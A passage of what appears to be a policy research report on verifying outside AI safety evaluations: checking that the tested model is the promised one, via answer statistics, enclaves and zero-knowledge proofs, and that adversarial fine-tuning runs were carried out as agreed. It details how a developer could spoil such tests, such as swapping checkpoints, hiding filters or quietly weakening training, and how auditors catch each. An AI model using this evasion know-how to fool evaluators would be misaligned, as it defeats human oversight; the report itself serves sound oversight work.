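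A fixed attack budget is also smaller relative to the cost of training a larger model. A million dollars would pay for nearly a quarter of gpt-oss's original training, but a much smaller share of the training of a model that took ten times as much computing power. A developer that adopted OpenAI's assumptions unchanged for a larger model would therefore test a relatively weaker attack.

Publishing the weights also let anyone who doubted OpenAI's result train gpt-oss and try a stronger attack. OpenAI knew this when it ran the test, and a careless attack of its own could have embarrassed it within weeks. Closed models don't face this check. A closed model's reviewers may be the only outsiders who ever see the evidence, so they need more of it than METR had.

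It is unclear whether any developer has let outsiders check an adversarial fine-tuning test since then. Other outside testing has continued. Shortly before Kimi K3's weights were due for release, UK AISI and CAISI measured how well the model developed exploits and attacked a simulated corporate network. SecureBio has tested a pre-release model checkpoint on sets of biology questions. Tests like these measure only what a model can do as supplied.

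OpenAI hopes to use methodology reviews in other cases where outsiders cannot practically run the tests. If developers use these reviews for closed models, they should also give evaluators at least the training logs and access to the tuned model, which evaluators can use without a computing cluster.

### Whether a developer would attack its own model hard enough

A developer usually gains from a weak attack, because if its staff find that training makes the model dangerous, the company may have to delay the release or pay for much stronger security. The staff also make dozens of choices about data, settings and stopping points, and they can defend almost any of them individually. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, criticizes developers more broadly for measuring safety privately and against standards they set themselves.

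A developer can end up running a weak attack without anyone cheating. A team that gets an alarming score will look for a mistake in the test, but it may not look as hard if the score is reassuring and a launch is close. Over many small decisions, this would make the attack weaker than anyone intended, as seems to happen when researchers test their own defences.

Developers also have reasons to attack their own models thoroughly. A company that plans to publish weights will not be able to recall them, and one that keeps them private needs to know how well to guard them. But the consequences of a weak test would come later, if at all, whereas everyone at the company can see the consequences of a delayed launch.

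One reply is that the developer has the best engineers and the most computing power. That is true, and for gpt-oss it may have outweighed everything else, but it doesn't show how hard the developer tried. To weigh ability against effort, suppose again that there is a 30% chance that an attacker could make the model dangerous. Suppose also that outsiders, with less computing power, would catch 60% of dangerous models, while the developer's staff would catch 90% at full effort but only 50% if they were half-hearted. If there is a one-in-three chance that the staff are half-hearted when the model is dangerous, they would catch about 77% of dangerous models overall. A negative result from the developer would then leave a 9% chance that the model is dangerous, compared with 15% after a negative result from the outsiders.

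On these figures, the outsiders' attack is more informative only if the chance that the developer makes a half-hearted attempt exceeds three in four. If a half-hearted attack would catch nothing, that threshold falls to one in three. The case for letting the developer run the attack therefore depends heavily on whether oversight can rule out the worst failures, even if it can't guarantee full effort.

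Reviewers can also ask for stronger runs. The gpt-oss case shows that this can work, since OpenAI added training data and tests it had not planned and published reasons for declining some other requests. But METR could only make recommendations, and only ones that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days. Reviewers would have more leverage if the contract let them order a fixed number of extra runs after seeing the first results. They also need to see enough of the training to know what to ask for, because a reviewer who has read only the plan is unlikely to discover, for example, that the learning rate was too low.

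The developer could also register its danger thresholds before the test, so that it could not change them after seeing the scores. METR would ideally like developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. It recognises that new tests make this difficult, and suggests as a compromise that developers regularly update concrete thresholds and share them with the public or outside reviewers before any test that uses them. OpenAI's internal registration does not meet even this lower standard, because nobody outside the company can confirm what it registered or when.

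A fixed threshold does not make the attack stronger, though. A model that could reach 60% after a serious attack might reach only 45% after a weak one, and so stay below a 54% threshold that the developer had registered in good faith. The developer would need to register the attack as well, including the computing budget, number of runs, range of settings and stopping rule. Reviewers could then compare the logs with the plan and ask about any departures. They would still have to verify that the logs describe the training that actually took place, for instance by recomputing parts of the run.

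## Checking which model was tested

An evaluator who works through the developer's interface, or on a laptop the developer has configured, sees only the model's output and has to trust the developer about what produced it. The output may come from the promised checkpoint, but it could also come from an earlier, weaker one, from a compressed copy that costs less to run, or from the right model behind a filter that blocks or rewrites some answers. In a fine-tuning test, the developer could also carry out the training as agreed and then use the original model, without the fine-tuning, to answer the evaluator's questions.

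Testing a different version could make the model look safer than it is. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* points out that developers have a motive to swap versions, since the most commercially useful version may not be the one that does best in an audit. A swap can also happen by accident. A company with dozens of checkpoints could connect an evaluator to the wrong one, and the mistake might go unnoticed because the company hoped for a low score.

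The same paper suggests giving each version of a model an arbitrary ID, so that outsiders can tell whether two tests used the same version without learning anything about it. This would prevent some honest mistakes, but a developer that wanted to mislead could attach the ID to any model.

A check helps even if it misses many swaps. In the earlier example, a test that catches 90% of dangerous models left an 11% chance that a passing model was dangerous, because there was a one-in-five chance that the developer of a dangerous model had spoiled the test. If swapping models were the only way to spoil the test, a check that exposed half of the swaps would reduce that 11% to about 7%.

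### Comparing answers

Models differ in how often they give each possible answer to a prompt. Asked to name an animal, one might say "elephant" 70% of the time and another 60%. An evaluator can use such differences to test whether two sets of answers came from the same model:

1. The evaluator chooses prompts with short answers on which models tend to disagree.
2. It collects many answers to each prompt from a source it trusts to be the promised model. These are the reference samples.
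3. It sends the same prompts, with the same settings, through the interface it wants to check. It scatters them among the real test questions so that the developer cannot easily pick them out.
4. It compares the frequencies and works out how often chance alone would produce so large a difference.

A model does not always give the same answer to the same prompt, so evaluators cannot reliably identify it by looking for identical answers. Most services choose each word partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero should make the model always choose the most likely word, yet Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that answers still vary at that setting, both from commercial interfaces and from models that people run on their own hardware.

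The number of samples depends mainly on how similar the two models are. Suppose the promised model gives a certain answer with probability *p* and the substitute gives it with probability *q*. To catch the substitute 90% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the evaluator needs roughly this many answers from each source:

*n* ≈ 10.5 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

If one model gives a particular answer 70% of the time and another gives it 60% of the time, telling them apart takes about 470 answers from each. If the rates are 70% and 69%, it takes about 44,500. An evaluator would therefore probably detect a completely different model quickly, but might miss a lightly compressed copy. Log-probabilities make the comparison much more precise, because a single query then gives the probability that the evaluator would otherwise have to estimate from hundreds of answers.

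Getting the reference samples is harder than doing the statistics. If the model is already on sale, the evaluator can buy answers through an ordinary customer account, preferably one the developer does not connect with the evaluation. Samples from an unreleased model can only come from the developer. Evaluators who had worked on the developer's premises could bring samples home and compare them with later samples from a remote interface, but a match would only show that the developer had supplied the same model both times, and it could be the wrong checkpoint.

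A selective swap is also hard to catch. A developer could serve the promised model for most prompts and a weaker one for prompts about pathogens, and prompts about animals would never reveal the swap. If a hidden filter affects one prompt in 1,000, the evaluator would need about 3,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and might not recognise the result as a filter. Prompts about the dangerous subject would work better, but the developer could see from them what the test is about.

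The evaluator has no reference samples for the tuned model, because only the developer has a copy. The evaluator can compare the tuned model with the original to check that something changed, which would expose a developer that had served the original again. This comparison would not show that the change came from the evaluator's data.

### Running the test in an enclave

An enclave is a sealed part of a processor. It encrypts what it holds in memory, so that even the owner of the machine should not be able to read it. Attestation is the signed statement an enclave issues about the code it ran. Together they let two parties who distrust each other run one computation on secrets from both:

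1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions and outputs only the scores. Each side computes the program's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single character of the program.
2. The program starts inside the enclave. The processor computes the hash of the code it has loaded and signs a statement containing it, using a key from the chipmaker.
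3. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with their own.
4. If everything matches, the developer sends its encrypted weights and the evaluator its encrypted questions, which only the enclave can decrypt.
5. The program runs, and the agreed results come out.

In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) call this a verifiable clean room. They write for Tinfoil, a company that provides enclaves, and list certainty about the weights among the benefits for auditors. But attestation covers the code, so by itself it shows only that the agreed program ran on some model. To identify the model, the program must also compute a fingerprint of the weights it loaded and include it in the signed result.

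A hidden filter could also go undetected. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's design, the developer supplies its own software for running the model and may want to keep the code secret. An evaluator who sees only the software's hash can tell whether the software has changed since the last test, but not whether it rewrites answers about pathogens. To check for a filter, someone both sides trust would have to read the code.

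The evaluator also has to trust the hardware. Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves many times, often with physical access to the machine, which a developer that hosts the test has. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design that does not require a chip both sides trust. The design treats signing keys and tamper-evident seals as extra layers of defence.

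Speed is less of an obstacle. McCann-Sayles and Verma report tests that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight H200 processors. The enclave slowed ordinary use by about 7%. With tools attached for reading the model's internals, it slowed the model by 33%, so a three-day evaluation would take four days. This larger slowdown occurred mainly because the tools made the main processor send the graphics processors many small instructions, which the enclave has to encrypt.

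### What the enclave trials involved

AISI, then called the UK's AI Safety Institute, tried the method with Anthropic in 2024, using a system provided by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and the questions were in the enclave. Each side could approve or refuse any computation, and the enclave certified that it had run only the code both sides had approved.

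Nothing in the trial was secret. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the questions came from a public biology dataset. Beers and Toner concluded that the foundational research problems were solved and that supporting larger models mainly required engineering. They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined lists among its early supporters, so they were not entirely detached. They also left it to future versions of the system to protect against a developer that swaps models, so the trial tested secrecy much more than model identity.

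OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two later evaluations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which, unlike the earlier model, is proprietary. AVERI, an auditing institute, ran one with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own prompts.

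| | UK institute and Anthropic, 2024 | AVERI and Singapore, with Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) |
| Test material | Public biology questions | Unreleased prompts |
| What the developer could see | The evaluation code, but not the questions | Neither the prompts nor the responses |
| What the evaluator could see | The results, but not the weights | Not the weights |
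| Training inside the enclave | None reported | None reported |

The Gemini evaluations show that a large company will put a commercial model into an enclave and let outsiders question it without seeing their questions. They are weaker evidence that the company did not substitute a different model, because OpenMined describes what each side could not see but not any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google serves to its customers. The enclaves also ran on Google's own cloud, so an evaluator who suspected Google would have depended on the enclave's protections against the company that owned the machines.

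Researchers have also proposed enclaves for deeper tests. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), combines an enclave with a standard interface for studying the model's internals and a controlled channel for data leaving the enclave. Evaluators would see analytical signals, such as measurements of the model's internal activity, but not the raw weights. What the developer could see would presumably depend on which of the paper's three layouts was used, since each distributes trust differently. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for use, but somebody still has to build and test the interface, so no training has taken place inside the proposed system. Pour Demain proposes a similar design, with tools that can read and steer the model's internal states and compute gradients for its inputs,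 but these capabilities fall short of training the weights.

Running a fine-tuning test in an enclave could keep the evaluator's training data as secret as its questions, but the memory needed for training is a difficulty. At 16 bytes per weight, full-parameter training of GLM-5.1 would take about 12 terabytes, or about 85 H200 processors, and the enclave would have to protect all of them and the connections between them. Adapter training needs much less memory and seems a more realistic place to start.

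If secrecy prevents the developer from seeing the prompts and responses, it also cannot notice an evaluator using an unmitigated model for something other than the test. The program could remove most of this danger by releasing only scores, but evaluators often need to read a model's failed answers to find out what went wrong with an attack.

### A proof for each answer

Evaluators can use cryptography to check the model without trusting the hardware. The developer first computes a short fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment, and publishes it. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights. Unlike an arbitrary ID, it cannot be reassigned to another model, because the developer cannot find different weights that match it.

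The developer then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines such a proof as a way for one party to prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the weights with this fingerprint produce this answer to this prompt.

It may seem odd that anyone could check such a statement without repeating the calculation. But checking can be much cheaper than computing. Suppose a provider multiplies two matrices, *A* and *B*, each with 8,192 rows and columns, and reports that the product is *C*. Doing the multiplication again in the ordinary way would take about 550 billion individual multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of numbers, *r*, and test whether

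*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

which takes about 200 million. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided that the checker draws *r* from a large enough range.

In this simple version, the checker needs the matrices. A zero-knowledge system lets the provider pass similar random tests on numbers that stay hidden. The provider first commits to every number in the calculation, then derives the tests from a hash of those commitments, so it cannot choose convenient tests or adjust its numbers after learning the tests.

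In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used a compact type of zero-knowledge proof to certify a model's results on a dataset while keeping its weights private. Slow proof generation has been an obstacle to using this method. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, producing a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, although the gap has narrowed over the past two years.

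### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents a much faster system called FlashProve. Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta that has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The provider needs one H100 processor and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

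Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that the resulting commitment covers about 16 million requests. The provider answers each request as usual and produces the proof afterwards. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and the user can check it without the weights in 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor.

The headline speed of about 110 tokens per second includes the prompt tokens. The Chinese technology journalist 孙 (2026) explains in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* that the researchers processed 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together in about 223 seconds. In the main test, each proof verified only one token of the reply. Proofs that verified every reply token took no measurably longer, and counting only those tokens gives a speed of about 39 per second.

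Producing the proofs took 70 to 95 times as much processor time as running the model normally, which an evaluator could accept. At Anthropic's speed, proofs for 10,000 short questions would take one H100 about 26 hours. The files would total 188 gigabytes, and a 24-thread computer would need about two days to check them one at a time.

Length is the more serious limit, because a prompt and its answer together cannot exceed 1,024 tokens. That is enough for most multiple-choice questions, but not for long laboratory protocols or nearly all work by AI agents, such as AISI's hacking tests with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The cap may not last. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that in August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced a system with a 16,000-token window, although the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

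In the main test, the proof showed that the token in the reply was the one the model scored highest. This fits greedy decoding, which always selects the highest-scoring token. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do usually sample many varied answers and keep the best, so they would need proofs that also cover the random sampling.

FlashProve also works on a slightly different model from the one a company would normally run. The researchers took a version of Maverick compressed to four bits per weight and converted it to whole-number arithmetic, because the proof has to reproduce every step exactly. A service that uses ordinary rounded decimals may occasionally output a different word, and the proof would then fail even though nobody had cheated. The developer could avoid this by letting evaluators test the whole-number version, but would then need to show that the conversion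 had not made the model less capable.

The system hides the weights and the intermediate calculations, but 孙 notes that it does not hide the model's architecture. Revealing the architecture does not harm Meta, since anyone can download Maverick, but the developer of a closed model may regard the number and size of its layers as a trade secret.

The software could also contain mistakes. The researchers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to establish that a false statement should not pass. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A slow verifier written in Lean agreed with the faster one used in practice on every test proof, which is encouraging.

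FlashProve is nonetheless much stronger against substitution than a comparison of answers. A single valid proof rules out a weaker checkpoint for that answer, however rarely the developer swaps models. FlashProve also exposes a filter that rewrites the reply, because the committed weights would not have produced the new text. If the developer secretly added instructions to the prompt, the proof would not match the prompt the evaluator sent. A refusal would pass only if it was trained into the committed weights.

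Evaluators could also use such proofs for negative results. According to 孙, Anthropic gives the example of a provider proving that a model used at least a million tokens on a piece of software without finding a flaw. A reader would then know that the attempt took place, but not whether anyone had prompted the model well.

### What a perfect proof leaves open

A commitment identifies a set of weights but does not show what the developer uses them for. A developer could commit to a weak checkpoint, give evaluators valid proofs that their tests ran on it, and sell a stronger one.

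Customers could help to catch a developer that serves them a different model from the one evaluators tested. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic expects evaluators to use the system to confirm that they are testing the model being served. If the developer published a fingerprint of the tested model, customers could demand proofs against the same fingerprint. Proving every answer would take far too much processor time, but FlashProve can prove an answer after it has been given, so customers could pick answers at random. At 70 to 95 times the normal processor time per proved answer, proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to 10% to the total. A developer that served everyone a different model would soon be asked for a proof it could not produce, as long as it could not predict which answers customers would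 choose.

This does not work for models that have no customers. A thief takes whatever is on the servers, which may include a newer checkpoint that only the company's staff use, or an unmitigated model that it never intended to sell. Proofs about some answers show only that those computations happened, not what else the company has. Outsiders would need some view of all the relevant machines to learn that. The design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses taps on the network cables, which record the traffic and commit to it. Inspectors can then examine the evidence on computers with no outside connection. This is a far bigger undertaking than an evaluation, and the developer would still have to declare every machine that needs a tap.

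A fine-tuned model has new weights, so it needs a new commitment. At 39 minutes each, committing to the results of 40 training runs on a model like Maverick would take about 26 hours, which is tolerable. But the new commitment has no visible relation to the original model's, because changing even one weight produces a completely different string. A developer could therefore start the training from a weaker model and still prove that the tuned weights gave the answer.

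Adapters offer a partial solution. Since the original weights stay fixed, the developer could commit to them and to the adapter separately. Each proof would then have to show that the answer came from those weights plus the adapter, so the developer could not start from a different model without breaking the proof. Full-parameter training changes the original weights, so the evaluator would need evidence about the training run itself. Even with an adapter, every proof would still be valid if the developer had stopped after ten training steps instead of ten thousand.

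## Checking that the training was carried out as agreed

A developer can start from the right model and still weaken a fine-tuning run, most simply by training less. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and gets a model trained for one pass over 50,000. That model has had a sixth of the agreed training but might still pass rough checks. The developer could also drop the most dangerous examples, or set the learning rate so low that the weights barely change. Or it could train exactly as agreed, save 20 checkpoints and give the evaluator the one that scores worst.

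Most research on this problem assumes that a provider cheats to save computing power. A developer may instead cheat to get a low score, and some ways of doing so save no computing power. Training at a bad learning rate takes as many processor hours as training at a good one, so proof that the developer used those hours does not show that it trained the model as agreed.

All of this can also happen by accident. A job may restart from the wrong checkpoint after a crash, or a misplaced decimal point may cut the learning rate to a tenth. The tuned model is just as weak either way, so the evaluator needs to find the fault but not prove intent. Intent still affects which checks work, because a developer that weakened the run on purpose can forge the records that would usually reveal an honest mistake.

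### Checks that need no new cryptography

Evaluators can start with the logs, which take almost no effort to check and reveal many honest mistakes. For example, a loss that never falls may mean that the learning rate is too low or that the data did not reach the model. But a plausible loss curve does not establish that the provider followed the agreed procedure, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *ReplayAudit*.

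Evaluators can get evidence that does not depend on the logs by planting something harmless in the data and testing whether the model learned it. In *vTune*, Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024) added an invented trigger phrase to the end of some prompts and an invented signature to the start of the matching answers. A model that answers the trigger with the signature has almost certainly trained on the planted examples. They tried this on OpenAI's fine-tuning service with GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the tuned models produced the signature every time.

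The test shows that training took place, but not how much. In one experiment, a small open model learned the signature from five planted examples, even among 100,000 others. With 50 planted examples in 10,000 and a pass mark of half the signatures, a provider that trained on a random 51% of the data would pass half the time. The pass mark in the main experiments was a tenth of the signatures, so training on a random tenth of the data would probably be enough to pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot confirm the number of training steps or distinguish full-parameter training from training an adapter.

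A skill that the model learns gradually, such as translating into an invented language, would make a better control for a fine-tuning test because the score would give some idea of how much training took place. The evaluator would still have to hide the control among the dangerous examples, or the developer could train properly on the control and skimp on the rest. Hiding it may be difficult. GPT-4o mostly failed to find the planted phrases, but in the recipe dataset a simple count of the most common ten-word phrases led to a planted example after a search of 0.5% of the data. Zhang and colleagues consider this attack unreliable because the provider does not know how long the phrases are, but a determined developer could try several lengths.

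Evaluators can also run the same attack on an open-weight model on their own computers. Suppose that 500 demonstrations raise the open model's score on a dangerous task from 20% to 45%, and the developer reports that the closed model went from 30% to 31%. The evaluators then know that the data can teach the task, and they have reason to ask the developer what happened. The difference does not prove a fault, because the closed model may resist this kind of training or may already have known what the examples teach. The open-model run is most useful before the closed run begins, because it can expose faulty data or a badly chosen learning rate in time to fix them. It also shows roughly how well a model should learn a planted skill in a given number of steps.

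The most thorough of these checks is to have a second team repeat the run on the closed model. If the first team's tuned model scores 31% and the second team's scores 52%, something went wrong in the first run. A second team that writes its own training program can also find bugs that everyone using the developer's software would share. But the second team needs the same access and about as much computing power as the first, and it may have to trust the same machines. Ordinary variation between runs also hides small shortfalls, so a difference between 31% and 34% would mean little.

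### Rerunning randomly chosen segments

Repeating a whole training run doubles the computation, so researchers have looked for ways to repeat only part of it. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, introduced the approach that later work followed. The trainer regularly records information about the model, along with the data used between records, signatures of that data, and the training settings. Someone else can then redo any stretch of the training and compare the result with the record.

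Newer designs also make the trainer fix the record before anyone chooses what to check. For a fine-tuning test, the procedure would go like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the starting weights, data, code and random seeds, and the developer makes a commitment to each.
2. The developer divides the run into segments, saves a checkpoint at the end of each one, and commits to that too.
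3. After the run, the evaluator draws some segments at random.
4. A party that both sides trust loads the checkpoint from the start of each chosen segment, redoes the training, and compares the result with the checkpoint from the end.

Each checkpoint has to contain more than the weights. Xia and colleagues also save the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data, because a change in any of these can change the training that follows.

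The chance of catching a false record depends on how many segments are false and how many the trusted party reruns. If *k* of *N* segments are false and the party reruns *s* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *n*. Suppose the developer has falsified 10 of 1,000 segments and the party reruns 100. Each false segment has a 90% chance of escaping, and the chance that all ten escape is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The party therefore finds at least one with a probability of about 65%, for a tenth of the cost of repeating the run. Raising that to 90% would take 205 segments.

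A developer that weakens a run by doing less training has to falsify far more than ten segments. If it skipped a quarter of all the segments, rerunning 20 at random would expose it more than 99% of the time. Jin and colleagues note that a better strategy for the developer is to cheat in as few places as possible. It could train honestly for 990 segments, put the original weights back in the next one, and train honestly for the last nine. The tuned model would have had almost no training, but only one segment would be false, and a random check of 100 would find it one time in ten.

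The trusted party can guard against this by always rerunning the last few segments and by measuring how far the weights moved in every segment, which requires no training. Xia and colleagues tested a related idea, concentrating the checks on steps where the reported loss or the size of the update looked unusual. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where the trainer had quadrupled the learning rate on some steps. When the trainer had skipped updates instead, none of the skipped steps looked unusual enough, and the audit took 38% longer than one that chose steps purely at random. The researchers also decided how many steps to check using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor would not have.

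In a separate demonstration on a model with seven billion weights, Xia and colleagues planted three faults in a run of 100 steps. The audit checked ten steps chosen at random, including one with a planted fault. The size of that step's update was recorded as zero, but the rerun gave 0.085, so the audit rejected the run. Training took about six minutes, and the audit took nearly two and a half.

Rerunning the code shows whether it produced the recorded result, but not whether it trained the model properly. If an accidental bug discards half the data, the rerun will discard the same half and the results will still match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a deliberate version of this problem, in which the "training" code overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data. Every segment would match even though no real training took place. Somebody therefore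 has to read the code, and a planted skill or a second team's own program is still useful even when every segment matches.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model produces its own training data during training. The record has to contain every answer, score and tool result, since a web page may have changed by the time someone repeats the search. The trusted party can redo the weight updates from that record, but it also has to check that the model gave each recorded answer at the stated point in the run.

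### Why honest reruns can differ

Two training runs carried out as agreed, with the same data, code and seeds, can still produce different weights because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but still round, and different chips split long sums in different ways, so their totals can differ. These differences can grow over many training steps.

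*Proof-of-Learning* dealt with this by accepting any result within a set distance of the recorded one. That tolerance turned out to be its main weakness. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), by a group that included the original authors, is one of several papers that found ways to forge a passing record. A trainer can also make small changes that each stay within the tolerance but add up over a run. This could matter a great deal for a fine-tuning test, because a learning rate slightly below the agreed one changes each update only a little.

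Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for evidence of the training data in the model's behaviour. A model temporarily overfits to examples it has just seen, so a checkpoint should do unusually well on the latest data. If it does not, the trainer may have left those data out. The trainer also commits to a random seed in advance. The method caught every attack then known in proof-of-learning research. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that it is poor at detecting data the trainer has secretly added. A developer could train on all of the evaluator's dangerous examples but weaken their effect by mixing in refusals.

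Other researchers have tried to remove the numerical differences. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds regularly, and records the direction of rounding whenever a number is close to a rounding boundary. An auditor with a different chip copies those rounding choices and gets identical weights. If the auditor's final checkpoint still differs from the trainer's, the two sides compare their checkpoints from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 1,024 checkpoints, about ten comparisons locate the disputed segment. *Verde* (2025) narrows the dispute further, to a single operation that a referee can redo.

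A simpler solution is to rerun the segments on the same type of chip with the same software, and to force every operation into a fixed order. Xia and colleagues tested this on 2,100 steps, using models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and reproduced every step bit for bit. This would suit a secure research environment, where the developer's own chips are available.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch so that anyone can redo any step on a different type of processor. This made training about five times slower than usual. *Hawkeye* (2026) may eventually reduce this slowdown by letting an ordinary processor imitate a graphics processor's rounding. It matched 100,000 small matrix multiplications exactly, but its developers have not yet built it into a full model.

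### Who can do the rerunning

Whoever reruns a segment of the training needs the weights, which the developer does not want to hand over. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a data centre that both sides trust, but the developer would have to send the weights there. Xia and colleagues assume an auditor who may inspect the model, which suggests the audit would take place on the developer's premises.

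Jin and colleagues run the checks in an enclave on the provider's side. Their enclave had 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for a large model, so they divide the training run into blocks by layer as well as by step. One block might cover four layers for eight steps. During training the provider commits to everything that enters and leaves each block, and the client later chooses blocks for the enclave to recompute. On a model with 14 billion weights, checking one such block took 78 seconds, and the records for 2,048 training examples filled 206 gigabytes. The client learns whether the recomputed block matched the provider's record but never sees the weights.

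This system accepts small numerical differences, so the earlier concern about tolerance applies here too. Jin and colleagues found that the changes needed to plant a backdoor or force wrong answers were far larger than the rounding errors in training. They did not report the same test for a learning rate slightly below the agreed one, a change that a developer seeking a low score might prefer.

Liu and Sharma record a fingerprint of the weights at every update, computed by projecting the weights onto a fixed set of directions, and rerun only occasional steps. A false update has to either alter the fingerprint or change many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch. Their fast version relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's machine. It assumes the trainer cannot forge this program, which is a strong assumption about a company with some of the world's best engineers.

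| Approach | Models tested | Cost to the trainer | Who reruns the segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rounding choices | 23 and 117 million weights | Extra precision and a stored log | An auditor with the model and data |
| Fixed order on matching chips | 7 to 14 billion, with adapters | 13% to 50% slower at 7 billion | An auditor who may inspect the model |
| Identical results on any chip | 1.6 billion, trained from scratch | About five times slower | Anyone, since the checkpoints are public |
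| Blocks checked in an enclave | 8 and 14 billion | 11% to 36% slower with full-parameter training | An enclave on the provider's side |
| Fingerprints with occasional reruns | 100 million to 2 billion | Up to 19% slower at 2 billion | A program beside the training run |

None of these tests used a model close to the size of a frontier model, for which storage alone could be a serious obstacle. In full-parameter training of a model with a trillion weights, each checkpoint holds the weights and the optimizer's two running averages. At four bytes per number, that is 12 terabytes per checkpoint, or 12,000 terabytes for 1,000 checkpoints. For an adapter with 0.78% as many numbers, 1,000 checkpoints would need about 94 terabytes. The developer could also save fewer checkpoints, but each check would then take longer.

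### Proofs of the whole run

A zero-knowledge proof could show that every training step followed the rules without anyone outside the developer needing the weights. For years, producing these proofs was far too slow. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that took 15 minutes per training step on a model with about ten million weights. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that takes less than a second for a model of that size. If proof time grew in proportion to model size, a proof that takes one second at that size would still take about 28 hours for a single update of a model with a trillion weights.

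Adapters reduce the work of proving the training because most of the weights stay fixed. In *VeriLoRA* (2025), Liao, Wang and colleagues describe a proof that covers an entire LoRA run, including the model's calculations, the gradients and the updates, and they report using it on models with billions of weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof, also for adapters, that should fail if the trainer skips or reorders updates, swaps in data that the agreement does not allow, or changes the settings. Unlike random checks, such a proof covers every segment, so it would detect a trainer putting the original weights back near the end.

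*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by proving the finished model's performance instead of the training. The developer commits to the model and proves its loss on text chosen for the audit, so the computation does not depend on the length of the training run. For the operations the system covers, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An evaluator could use this to confirm that the tuned model had reached an agreed loss on examples kept out of the training data. If the model fell short, the proof would not show whether the developer had cut the run short or the full run had worked poorly.

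A proof of training can also be valid when the developer has chosen the wrong run to prove. For example, the developer could carry out 40 runs and submit the weakest, or submit an early checkpoint from a good run. The evaluator can prevent some of this by fixing the number of runs and the rule for choosing a checkpoint in advance, and by testing several checkpoints from each run. The evaluator still would not see runs that the developer never declared, but these would help the developer little if it had already committed to the data, settings and seeds of the declared runs.

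### A faithful run of a poor attack

Xia and colleagues state that passing their audit does not establish the quality of the final model. This is a modest limitation for a paying customer, who can try the model and see whether it does the job. But an evaluator who gets a low score on a dangerous task cannot tell from the score whether the model lacks the ability or the attack was too weak to bring it out.

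The diluted attack in *TamperBench* made a poorly defended model look safe, which shows how large the error can be. A developer could run that attack exactly as specified, with every rerun segment matching bit for bit and a zero-knowledge proof covering the whole run. An evaluator who had ordered only that attack would still need a stronger one and the budget to run it, and further checks on the run would not reveal this.

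## Who controls access and publication

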